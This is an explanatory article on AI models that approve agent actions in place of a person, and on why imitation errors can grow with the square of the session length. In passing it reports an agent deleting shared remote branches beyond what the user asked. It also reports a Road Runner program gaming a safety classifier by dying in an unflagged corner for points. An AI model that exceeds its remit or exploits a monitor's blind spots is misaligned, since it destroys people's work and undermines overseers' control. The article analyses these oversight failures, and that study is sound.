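# Error accumulation when a model predicts human approval in place of a person

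## How a model comes to approve actions in a person's place

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It runs commands, edits files and sends messages, then uses the results to choose its next step. Some of those steps delete things or reach other people, so the makers of agents usually include an *approver*, a person or model that allows or blocks each action before it happens. At first the approver was the user. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In its auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second model reviews the actions instead.

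A *model approver* predicts, or stands in for, the decision a person would have made about an action, and some of its predictions are wrong. Errors accumulate when a wrong decision leads to situations the model handles less well, where it makes more wrong decisions. These errors aren't independent, so counting them isn't enough. *Drift* is the widening gap between what happens under the model and what would have happened under the person. Imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to copy an expert, has a well-known worst case of this kind, where the performance lost to small errors grows with the square of the number of steps.

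Developers let a model approve actions because there are too many for people to review well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent may need several pieces of personal data for a single request, and that stopping to ask about each one defeats the purpose of having an agent.

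### One session, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clean up the old branches in a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of work in the repository, and many branches exist both on the programmer's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent first proposes to list the branches, and the approver allows it. The agent then proposes to delete four branches on the programmer's machine whose work is already in the main version, and the approver allows that too. Next, the agent proposes to delete every branch on the shared server whose name matches a certain pattern. The programmer would have blocked this, because "old branches" meant the local ones and a colleague still needs two of the branches on the server.

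The example closely resembles a real incident. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a user asked for the same clean-up and the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern match and issued the delete command.

Each decision in such a session affects what the agent proposes next. If the approver blocks the deletion of the branches on the server, the agent asks what the programmer meant or tries something narrower. If the approver allows it, an automated build that relied on one of the branches starts to fail, and the agent, still tidying, proposes deleting the build's configuration file as a leftover. The agent would never have made that last proposal if the programmer had been supervising it.

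Three terms from imitation learning are useful here. The *state* is everything that bears on the decision at a given step: the programmer's request, the log of what the agent has done so far, the current repository, and the proposed action. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) uses nearly the same information for its own model approver. At each step, the model receives a note of the user's preferences, the task, the kind of application, the trace of earlier actions and outcomes, and the proposed action, and the agent continues only once the model has answered. A *policy* is a rule that turns states into decisions. The programmer has one, though nobody could write it out in full, and the model approver has a similar one. The *horizon*, T, is the number of consecutive decisions in a session, which might be ten for a quick tidy-up and could be hundreds for an overnight job.

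An approver only approves or rejects actions that an agent picks, so the agent is part of the approver's environment. The standard results in imitation learning concern a learner that picks the actions itself, such as a program that steers a car, so it is not obvious how far they apply to an approver.

### Where the stand-in comes from

An early and unusually clear example is *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), in which a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any move that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. In Pong, a catastrophe meant letting the paddle go too near the bottom of the screen. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained an image classifier on the record of blocked and unblocked moves, and it permanently replaced the person. The classifier stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space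 Invaders. In Road Runner, where the ways to die were more varied, it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

This is *behaviour cloning*, which means fitting a model by ordinary supervised learning to an expert's recorded decisions, in this case decisions about what to block. Later model approvers differ a good deal in whose decisions they copy. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in invented scenarios, then predicted each person's remaining answers from that person's earlier ones and from the answers of similar people. Chen and colleagues trained their model on 7,767 reviewed steps, but two language models wrote the labels, and the researchers stepped in where the two disagreed and when they audited the test set. Anthropic's classifier is a general-purpose model prompted with fixed instructions for working out what a command really does and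 whether the user authorised it. The company describes the result as "a substitute for a human approver".

It is not obvious what these models should predict. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since fatigue may explain them just as well. They also want tools to distinguish a user who rejects one action from a user who rejects the whole approach. In the repository example, a programmer who has clicked "allow" thirty times may allow the server deletion too, and a model that learned from those clicks would then predict the programmer's response correctly by approving it. Any figure for "agreement with humans" therefore depends on whether those humans were paying attention.

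### Two kinds of mistake, and where to measure them

A *wrong approval* is an action that the model allows and the person would have blocked, such as the deletion on the shared server. A *wrong denial* is an action that the model blocks and the person would have allowed, such as the removal of the four finished local branches. Reports on classifiers use other names for these errors, and the names vary. Anthropic calls it a false negative when its classifier allows a dangerous action, because the "positive" finding for that classifier is danger. Wu and colleagues count a granted permission as the positive, so in their tables the same mistake is a false positive.

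A wrong approval can destroy a colleague's work, while a wrong denial in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry, because Anthropic returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path. But a wrong denial still affects the rest of the session. The agent that could not delete the local branches may attempt something more unusual, which the approver then has to judge instead.

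The *error rate*, ε, is the chance per decision that the model disagrees with the human, and it depends on which situations are counted. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the usual definition for behaviour cloning, which takes ε over the states that the expert encounters. For an approver, this means recording sessions that a person supervised, asking the model for its verdict at each step, and counting the disagreements. This procedure is sensible, but it can miss states that the model creates once it is in charge. For example, the recordings contain few states, perhaps none, in which the server branches have just disappeared and the log shows an approval.

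*Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations a model learned from and those it meets in use. It also occurs in robotics, when a slightly misaligned grasp leaves the robot with a scene that no demonstration contained. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the learned policy runs on its own.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

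Everything described so far happens within one session, where each decision changes the state for the next. This is the fast loop, and it ends when the session does. The next job starts with an empty log, but the deleted branches are not restored.

The slow loop runs across rounds of training. A model's approvals and denials can become training data for the next version of the agent, which then makes different proposals. They can also train the next version of the approver, which then learns the old one's mistakes as if they were a person's opinions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents ask users for approval as they work and that developers can use those interactions for further training.

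The most familiar slow loop is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on those judgments so that it can score any new answer by predicting how people would have judged it. They then adjust the language model over many trial answers to raise its scores. They use a reward model because no person could read all of those answers. Like a model approver, the reward model stands in for human judgment, but it gives a score instead of a yes or no, and it works during training instead of during use. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes two ways for an expert to teach a machine, by grading what it does or by demonstrating the task.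 A reward model combines the two because it learns to imitate the expert's grading.

The Road Runner experiment is a small example of the slow loop failing. The program kept learning while the classifier watched it, and it received a penalty whenever the classifier blocked a move. With an early version of the classifier, deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames they climbed almost to the rate of a program with no supervision. Saunders and colleagues found from the videos that the program had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of an easy level for more points, and the classifier apparently did not recognise that corner as dangerous. The classifier had not changed, and its error rate on the original recordings was the same as on the first day. But the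 program had kept changing, in effect searching at random for dangerous moves the classifier would miss, and it was rewarded for repeating the ones that earned more points.

The researchers then spent twenty minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the classifier, and deaths fell by a factor of twenty. This quick repair was possible only after somebody had watched the videos.

The same could happen to a coding agent. If developers trained it to finish tasks while a model approved its actions, and that model overlooked deletions inside long clean-up scripts, training would favour long clean-up scripts.

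### What 95% agreement leaves open

A high rate of agreement with people, which developers like to cite, doesn't show that a model approver blocks the actions a person would block. At Anthropic's figure of 97% approval, a person allows 970 of 1,000 permission requests and blocks 30. A model that allows everything agrees with the person 97% of the time but catches none of the 30. A model with 95% agreement makes 50 mistakes. These could all be wrong denials, which would make it overcautious but safe. They could also be 30 wrong approvals and 20 wrong denials, which would mean it allowed every action the person would have blocked.

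In published results, a single accuracy or error rate can hide large errors of a particular kind. The permission predictor that Wu and colleagues built was right 85.1% of the time overall but only 59.1% of the time on payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have granted. In the social domain it erred more toward granting, and it granted 23.3% of the requests that users would have refused. Chen and colleagues let their approver answer "ask the user" as well as "execute" and "refuse", and they tested other models on the same choice. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, asked needlessly in 3.7% of the cases that were fine to execute, but it chose to execute in more than 57% of the cases where it should have asked.

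Splitting the average into its two kinds of mistake helps, but it doesn't show how mistakes accumulate in the fast loop. If every decision carried an independent 5% chance of error, a session of 50 decisions would contain 2.5 mistakes on average and would have none about 8% of the time. That is already poor, and mistakes would accumulate faster than linearly if each one made the next more likely. Sessions that a person steered can't be used to determine whether this happens, because the model's mistakes never took effect in them. In the slow loop, agreement on today's proposals doesn't show how well the model would judge proposals from a future agent.

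### Approval-directed agents

The idea of having an AI system act on predicted approval is older than coding agents. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a particular human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano offered this as an alternative to giving a machine a goal and letting it work out the means. He expected its failures to be milder, because careless ratings would produce a careless agent, whereas a badly specified goal can lead an agent to work against its owner and hide it.

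In the repository, an approval-directed agent would compare listing the branches, deleting the local ones, deleting the remote ones and asking what the programmer meant, then do whichever it predicts the programmer would rate best. This relies more on the prediction than using a model approver to filter proposals that come from elsewhere. A filter does harm when it happens to receive a bad proposal that it wrongly approves, but an agent that takes the top-rated action out of many tends to pick actions that the predictor overrates. Christiano saw a version of this problem even with perfect prediction, because the overseer might rate some actions highly without understanding them. As a remedy, he suggested choosing the agent's internal steps of reasoning by predicted approval as well.

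Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, re-examined the proposal in 2026. Byrnes rejects the training methods that Christiano later built around it but thinks the core idea may be worth saving. A powerful AI system might need billions or trillions of judgments on its plans, far more than people could supply, so a learned model has to take the overseer's place. Byrnes asks what happens when the model's judgments differ from those of the person it was meant to copy, but leaves the question open.

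Research on imitation learning is relevant because it has long studied learned substitutes for experts and how they fail. For predicted approval, the main questions are whether the error grows with the square of the horizon, as it can in the worst case for imitation, or more slowly, and what limits the error when people can label or check only a small share of the decisions.

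## Why imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces imitation learning to Dean Pomerleau's work on automated driving, published in 1989. Pomerleau drove a vehicle called NavLab while a computer recorded coarse camera images and the matching steering angles. A small neural network learned to predict the angle from the image, and then steered the vehicle. Bagnell uses a video-game version to explain how the basic method fails. Sooner or later the learned driver steers a little differently from the human. The car is then slightly off-centre, a position the human rarely drove in, so the image looks unlike most of the training images and another error becomes more likely. That error takes the car nearer the edge of the road, where there are even fewer training examples, and often the car leaves the road.

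### The bound and its proof

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Give every step a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as a single step can be. Add up the costs over a session of T steps and average over many sessions. Write J(expert) for the result when the expert decides and J(learner) for the result when the learner does. Now suppose that, in the states the expert encounters, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. Then, in the form that Ross and colleagues give the theorem,

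J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

If a learner errs once in a thousand decisions, the bound allows its total penalty over a 100-step session to exceed the expert's by up to 10, where the worst possible total is 100. If each error added a penalty of 1 at its own step and had no further effect, the excess would be 0.1. The bound holds for any penalties in the permitted range, so using it doesn't require specifying the penalty for a bad step.

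Suppose the same session is run twice with the same random draws, once with the expert choosing the actions and once with the learner. Until the learner first picks a different action, both runs pass through the same states, and on the expert's states the learner's chance of erring averages ε per step. The chance that it departs from the expert at least once in T steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. After it departs, nothing limits its error rate, so it may be wrong at every remaining step, for a loss of at most T. The expected loss is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

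The T²ε bound is a little loose, because a departure at step 90 of 100 can affect only 11 steps. If the learner is equally likely to depart at every step, counting only the remaining steps roughly halves the bound, to T(T+1)ε/2, or 5.05 in the example. But a learner's errors may all fall at the start of the session, in which case the full T²ε is possible.

The square arises because developers usually measure the error rate ε on the expert's recordings, since they can't measure it on the states the learner reaches until the learner has run. The recordings don't show how the learner behaves after it first departs from the expert, so the proof must assume the worst possible behaviour from then on. If developers measured ε on the states the learner reaches, the expected number of mistakes in a session would be Tε by definition, even if the mistakes bunched together.

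### Two examples where the growth is real

An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, so it matters whether any learner does this badly. Kääriäinen described an example at a 2006 workshop, and Sokolov's university lecture *Behavioral Cloning* (2018) derives it step by step.

A program labels a sequence with zeros and ones, one position at a time, using the preceding label to predict the next. In training it is given the correct preceding label, but in use it has only its own preceding prediction. Suppose the correct labels in a sequence are all ones, and the program has learned to repeat the preceding label but slips with a small probability ε at each position. It is almost always right on the training data. In use, however, one slip turns a one into a zero, and the program then copies the zero until another slip turns it back.

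The label at position t is wrong if the program has slipped an odd number of times by then, which has probability ½[1 − (1−2ε)^t]. Adding this up over all T positions gives the expected number of mistakes:

T/2 − [1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2.

At T = 100 and ε = 0.001 this comes to 50 − 45.8 + 0.5, or about 4.7 mistakes. Independent errors would give 0.1, and the bound is 10.

Those 4.7 mistakes are spread very unevenly across sequences. About 90% of sequences contain no slip and therefore no mistakes. The other 10% contain about 50 wrong labels each. Someone who checked five complete sequences would find no mistakes about 60% of the time, and might reasonably conclude that the program worked.

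The table keeps ε at 0.001 and lengthens the sequence.

| Horizon T | Expected mistakes if errors were independent | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | The bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 100,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the mistakes by about 86, close to the hundredfold increase that quadratic growth would give. The growth slows in longer sequences. Eventually the program is wrong about half the time, and from then on the mistakes grow only in proportion to the length.

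Sokolov points out that real machine-translation systems learn in the same way. In training, they predict each word from the correct preceding words, a practice called teacher forcing, but in use they continue from their own words. Researchers call the resulting weakness exposure bias, and some have suggested that it explains why translation systems sometimes produce text unrelated to the original.

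Ross and Bagnell's example reaches the bound exactly. A session starts in state A. The right action there leads to state B, where the expert spends the remaining T − 1 steps, and the wrong action leads to state C, which the expert never visits. The learner errs with probability Tε in A, never in B, and always in C. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, as before, it has a 10% chance of erring at the first step. Its error rate on the expert's recordings is only 0.1%, because 99 of every 100 recorded decisions come from B. When the learner acts on its own, in one session out of ten it goes to C and is wrong at all 100 steps, so it averages 10 errors per session.

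Here all the risk comes from a single decision, which makes up 1% of the test. In any session like this, with one dangerous moment and many routine ones, an error rate averaged over all decisions will make the dangerous moment look safer than it is.

However, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that behaviour cloning would never produce the learner in this example, because a single recorded session contains the right action in both A and B. A learner that copied those actions would stay on the expert's path and lose nothing. Ross and Bagnell had shown that a learner with error rate ε *can* lose T²ε, but not that training produces such learners.

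So Rajaraman and colleagues built a harder case. Their learner has N recorded sessions from a world with a fixed number of states, some so rare that they may be missing from the recordings. When the learner reaches a missing state, it can only guess, and a bad guess leaves it lost for the rest of the session. The chance of first meeting such a state at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a bad guess there loses the remaining T − t steps. Summed over t, the expected loss is again of the order of T²ε, until it reaches the ceiling of T. In the worst case, no learning algorithm avoids this loss, even one that can question the expert while it practises for N sessions.

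Their results also show that if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, behaviour cloning loses at most an amount proportional to the number of states times T²/N, which is the best any method can guarantee without further assumptions. If sessions became twice as long, developers would need four times as many recordings to keep the same guarantee.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and Bagnell tested their methods on two video games, and Ross and colleagues used both games again in the paper that restates the theorem. In each game, the baseline was plain supervised imitation.

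The first game was Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A person steered a kart at fixed speed around a floating track, which the kart could fall off at any point. The model received a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels five times a second and set the joystick's position. One lap supplied about 1,000 training examples. According to Bagnell, the model trained on the person's laps fell off three or four times per lap. Training on more laps didn't help. Ross and colleagues explain that the person's laps were all very similar and did not teach the model how to recover from its own mistakes.

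Bagnell rejects two more ordinary explanations, that the model, a simple linear predictor, was too crude for the task and that it had memorised its training data instead of learning from them. The model could predict the steering well enough, and its error on recordings held back from training was close to its error on the training data. The best evidence that a linear model was good enough for the track, given the right examples, is that the same kind of model stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of DAgger. This method retrains the learner on the expert's labels for states the learner itself has reached, and its error bound can grow in proportion to T.

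The second game was Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs through a stage full of gaps, obstacles and enemies. The expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact result of each action. Five times a second, the learner chose which of four buttons to press, using 27,152 yes-or-no features of Mario's surroundings and recent actions. Ross and colleagues scored it by the distance Mario covered before dying, finishing or running out of time. Again, the plain learner's performance stagnated as they added data, up to about 100,000 examples.

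In one common failure, Mario ran up against an obstacle and stayed there. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so the recordings didn't show what to do when pressed against one. This is close to Kääriäinen's sequence, since one badly timed jump puts the learner in a state where its usual action keeps it there. With a limit of 60 seconds per stage, the learner could repeat that action up to 300 times.

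These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism but much weaker evidence that errors grow with the square of the horizon. Ross and colleagues did not vary the length of the task to see how total error grew. They could hardly have found quadratic growth in falls in the kart game anyway, because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, so one bad turn could not ruin the rest of a long race. A learner that falls three times in one lap should fall about thirty times in ten laps. Mario stuck against the wall is closer to the worst case, because nothing in the game moved him away.

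Errors do not always compound, as a third experiment in the same paper shows. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, from left to right, using the image of each letter and the identity of the letter before. As in Kääriäinen's example, the program trained with correct preceding letters and then had to work from its own predictions. It still identified 83.6% of letters correctly, against 82% for a version that used the images alone. DAgger raised the figure to 85.5%, which suggests that training on correct letters had lowered accuracy slightly.

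This is probably because each image provides new evidence. The input for each letter had 128 pixel features and 26 features for the preceding guess, and Ross and colleagues note that only the 26 depended on the program's earlier output. A wrong guess about one letter could cause an error on the next, but a clear image could prevent it. Kääriäinen's program, by contrast, could use only its own last answer.

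### When the bound is uninformative

T²ε is an upper bound, as the handwriting program illustrates. A learner may make mistakes that do no harm, or return to familiar states within a step or two. The proof ignores both possibilities and assumes that every step after a departure is as bad as possible. Later work replaces the square with slower growth under extra conditions. Bagnell suggests the more modest change of reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can do damage, instead of the number of decisions in the session. For the kart, this is the time until the game puts it back on the track, while for Mario it can be the rest of the stage.

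The bound also stops being useful quite early. The total loss over T steps can't exceed T, so the bound adds no information once T²ε exceeds T, which happens when T exceeds 1/ε. Rajaraman and colleagues accordingly write the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bound stops being informative after 1,000 decisions. At 5%, the rate of a model approver that agrees with people 95% of the time, it would do so after 20. Longer sessions can still go well, but the error rate on the expert's states no longer limits how badly they can go.

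A reassuring guarantee requires much lower error rates than these. For the theorem to ensure that a learner does worse than the expert by at most the equivalent of one worst-case step over a session of 500 decisions, the learner could err in no more than one in 250,000 of the expert's states. Very few developers could measure a rate that low, since they would need millions of expert decisions to see a handful of errors. ε also refers to fresh sessions with the expert, and a learner that matches every decision in its training recordings can still err in states those recordings missed.

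People are also less consistent than the expert in the simplest version of the theorem, who always takes the same action in the same state. Someone who approves a command on Monday may block it on Friday. Rajaraman and colleagues note that a bound of the same form holds if ε is redefined as the average distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. If a person would block a certain command 30% of the time and the model would block it 10% of the time, the distance for that command is 20 percentage points. The theorem still compares the learner only with that person, so a learner that perfectly copies a careless expert has a performance gap of zero.

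The last condition is that the environment stays fixed. It can involve chance, but the rule that turns a state and a decision into the next state has to be the same when the learner is in charge as it was when the developers measured ε. A race track meets this condition because its shape does not change in response to the driver. The Road Runner program broke it because the program kept learning after the classifier had replaced the person. A coding agent that nobody retrains can meet the condition for the length of a session, even if its proposals are erratic. Once its developers retrain it, it makes different proposals, so even a person supervising it would meet different states. The old ε was measured before that change, so the developers have to measure it again before the theorem applies.

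## When imitation errors grow more slowly, or faster

The T²ε bound assumes that a learner incurs the maximum loss at every step after its first mistake, which was too pessimistic for the kart. Later researchers replaced this assumption with specific properties of the task, the expert and the learner. Under favourable conditions, the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the session, but it can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, like a steering angle.

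### The cost of a single mistake

*Recoverability* is a limit, written μ, on how much one wrong decision can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Pick any state at any step and let the expert act from there to the end. Then go back to the same state, force one wrong action, and let the expert act from the next step on. μ is the largest drop in expected total reward that this can produce, over every state, step and wrong action. In symbols, if Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and leaving the rest to the expert, then

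Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a) ≤ μ.

When each step earns between 0 and 1, μ can be anything from 0 to T.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a world that contains both extremes. A driver who turns the wrong way at a cliff edge falls off and earns nothing more, so one mistake can lose almost all of the session's reward. On a safe slope, a wrong turn leads to a rest area, and a driver who knows the way out loses little. Because μ is the largest loss from a single mistake anywhere, one cliff edge makes it large even if the rest of a long road is safe.

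To see how μ affects the growth rate, imagine sessions in which the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert for the rest. Increasing k from 0 to T takes us from a session run entirely by the expert to one run entirely by the learner. Each increase of one gives the learner one more decision before the expert takes over, so it adds at most μ times the learner's chance of erring at that step to the loss. Over all T steps, the added loss is at most μTε. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and μ = 5, this bound is 0.5, compared with 10 for the T²ε bound.

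However, this ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches, and recordings of the expert only cover the states that the expert reaches. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) describe a world with a bad state that the expert never visits and that only one action leads out of. An expert placed there would take that action and recover at once. But a learner trained only on recordings can't know which action to take, and if there are at least as many actions as steps, it probably won't guess the right one in time. With S states and N recorded sessions, its loss still grows as ST²/N. A learner that can practise for N sessions and question the expert along the way loses only about μST/N.

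The earlier paper by Rajaraman and colleagues also dealt with small discrete problems. In it, asking the expert questions didn't improve the worst case, because nobody could leave the bad state, so learning what the expert would do there didn't help.

That paper also gives a way to slow the growth without asking the expert any questions. If the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state, as it might with a perfect simulator, it can generate extra sessions by replaying the expert's known decisions. For a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same state, the loss then grows at most as ST^(3/2)/N. Making sessions four times as long multiplies this bound by eight, instead of sixteen.

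### Treating a whole session as one example

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error of a learner limited to recordings often need not grow with the square of the session length T, although the results above suggested that it usually would. They studied behaviour cloning with *logarithmic loss*, which developers also use to train language models. The penalty is log(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave to the action that the expert took. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

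Adding these penalties over a session is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The product is the chance that the learner, shown the same states, would have made all the expert's decisions. Training on the sum therefore favours learners that reproduce entire sessions.

For a deterministic expert, the proof runs as follows. Let R be the most that a session can earn. A session in which the learner never disagrees with the expert loses nothing, and any other session loses at most R. So the expected loss is at most R times the chance of at least one disagreement. That chance is the same whichever of the two is in charge, because both runs are identical until the first disagreement. Distribution shift drops out of the argument at this point. Finally, fitting n recorded sessions with logarithmic loss brings the chance of a disagreement down to the order of log M/n, where M is the number of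 candidate policies the learner chooses from. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R log(2M/δ)/n,

where J is now the expected total reward.

For example, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded sessions and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.014R. If a session earns one point for success and nothing otherwise, the learner's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, regardless of session length. If every step can earn a point, the learner scores at most 1.4 points less than the expert over 100 steps and 14 points less over 1,000.

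The T²ε theorem still holds. In the older analysis, the error rate per decision falls to about log M/n, and the theorem multiplies that rate by T². Foster and colleagues bound the chance of any error in a session directly, which removes one factor of T.

The table gives their rates for deterministic experts, leaving out constants. Rewards are sparse if the total stays below a fixed R no matter how long the session is, and dense if every step can earn up to 1. In the last column, m is the largest number of candidate rules at any one step.

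| Rewards | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | R log M / n | T R log m / n |
| Dense (R = T) | T log M / n | T² log m / n |

A learner shares parameters if one set of weights makes the decision at every step, as in the transformer networks behind language models. Without sharing, it has to fit a separate rule for each step, and each session supplies only one example per rule. The quadratic rate still applies in that case. The worst cases of Rajaraman and colleagues also belong here, because in them the expert's action in a given state can change from one step to the next.

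Like a learner trained with logarithmic loss, one that minimises its number of mistakes also gets the linear rate if it reproduces every recorded decision exactly. But if training leaves even a small share of mistakes, the extra factor of T can return. With logarithmic loss, stopping slightly short of the best fit adds a loss that grows with T only to the extent that R does.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

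Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks whose length they could vary. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks to the right, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player destroys enemies. The experts were neural networks, which the researchers made deterministic for the recordings. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert but started from random weights, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. The researchers also rescaled the rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every length, which makes the rewards sparse.

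As sessions lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the Walker2d learner's shortfall hardly changed, and the Beamrider learner's shrank slightly. Foster and colleagues suspect that longer sessions helped because each one contains more decisions to learn from.

In the language task, however, the learner's shortfall grew as the strings got longer, with the number of recordings fixed. A small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets, closing each in the right order, and it earned a point only if the whole string was valid. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the task, because longer strings need a more complex rule, so log M grows with T even though the network shares its parameters. In support, they found that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with length. It rose much less in a simple driving game, where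 the learner also got only slightly worse.

This explanation is plausible, but a rough measure on two tasks is weak evidence for it. The experiments also can't show that logarithmic loss made the difference, because squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the driving game. A long session with a coding agent is probably more like the brackets than the walking figure, because early events continue to matter.

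### Whether it helps to question the expert

If recordings alone can give a linear rate, questioning the expert may add little. Foster and colleagues describe a world with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least a constant times T/n. This limit holds even though mistakes there are easy to repair (μ = 1), and even for a learner that asks the expert about every step of its own sessions. So when the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent it with parameters shared across steps, interaction can't improve on the linear rate without further assumptions. If each step has separate parameters, interaction can still help, because μ replaces R in the bound.

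Foster and colleagues still expect interaction with the expert to help in practice. In one of their examples, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the second move can easily repair a bad first one. A learner with only recordings of the expert has to learn the first move, while one that can ask the expert questions only needs to learn the repair.

The comparison also depends on whether one counts sessions or the expert's answers. Foster and colleagues count sessions, each of which takes T answers to label. Li and Zhang count answers. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current learner, picks one state at random from the session, asks the expert about it, and updates the learner. After N answers, the learner's loss is at most about μT log M/N. The same number of recorded decisions makes up N/T sessions, for which the behaviour cloning bound is about RT log M/N. Asking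 the expert is therefore more efficient when μ is much smaller than R, unless an answer on demand is much harder to get than a recorded decision. Li and Zhang tested both methods on four simulated walking tasks with 1,000-step sessions, and on several of them STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels.

In the cliff example, neither kind of data works well alone. The expert never reaches the rest area, so a cloned driver that gets there doesn't know how to leave. A driver that learns only from its own trips keeps falling off the edge before it has seen much of the road. Li and Zhang's hybrid method learns about the edge from recordings, then goes to the rest area and asks the expert what to do there. They prove that it can match the expert with a small number of questions, while behaviour cloning still loses an amount proportional to T with roughly T times as many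 recordings.

### Experts who vary their decisions

A person who sometimes approves and sometimes blocks the same command is a *stochastic* expert, and copying one takes far more data than copying someone consistent. A few records are enough to distinguish someone who always blocks a command from someone who never does, but distinguishing a 50% block rate from a 51% block rate takes roughly 10,000.

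For dense rewards and a stochastic expert, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order T√(log M/n). Keeping the total loss below a fixed amount therefore requires a hundred times as many recordings when sessions are ten times as long, compared with ten times as many for a deterministic expert. In general, this quadratic requirement is unavoidable, even if the learner can question the expert. The requirement is weaker when the expert's variation has little effect on the outcome. If no single action can change the expected total by more than a small fixed amount, the number of recordings grows in proportion to T, as it does with a deterministic expert.

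All this assumes that the learner should copy the expert's variation. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) treats the variation as noise. At each step, the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and a noise policy otherwise. The learner has to match the good policy. A user who normally reads permission requests but sometimes clicks without looking is roughly this kind of expert.

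Once the noise rate η exceeds about 1/T, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with their length T. At 5% noise, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings would be free of noisy decisions, and a single noisy decision can lead the rest of the recording into states the careful expert would not have reached. If the learner instead runs its own sessions and asks the noisy expert about the states it reaches, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially, because the expert's answers, though just as noisy, no longer determine which states come next.

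Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers, with 20% of the expert's outputs corrupted, and on school mathematics problems. Their interactive method clearly beat behaviour cloning when noise was high and performed about as well when noise was low.

Most of their theory assumes that the learner knows the amount and form of the noise. When the learner doesn't, their results require a deterministic good policy and moderate noise. If the noise always lands on the same wrong action, η must be below one half. A user who approves a dangerous command by reflex more than half the time therefore can't teach a model to block it, however many questions the model asks.

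### Learners that cannot copy the expert

The linear rate also requires that some setting of the learner's weights would reproduce the expert's policy. Researchers call a learner *misspecified* if it has no such setting, which often happens because the person knows something that the model's input leaves out. For example, the programmer may remember that a colleague still needs a branch, although the log has no record of this.

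Even the best policy available to the learner may disagree with a deterministic expert on a share ε of the expert's decisions. Foster and colleagues note that behaviour cloning trained to minimise the number of mistakes can then lose reward on the order of RTε. With dense rewards, this loss is again on the order of T²ε, and recording more sessions doesn't reduce it.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask whether better training could prevent this. They compare the whole sessions the learner produces with the expert's, using a statistical distance that is zero when the two match. Ordinary training with logarithmic loss can leave the learner about T times as far from the expert as the best policy it could have chosen. Every method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including some interactive methods,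 has a worst case like this. In that worst case, though, the best policy is so close to the expert that T times its distance is still tiny.

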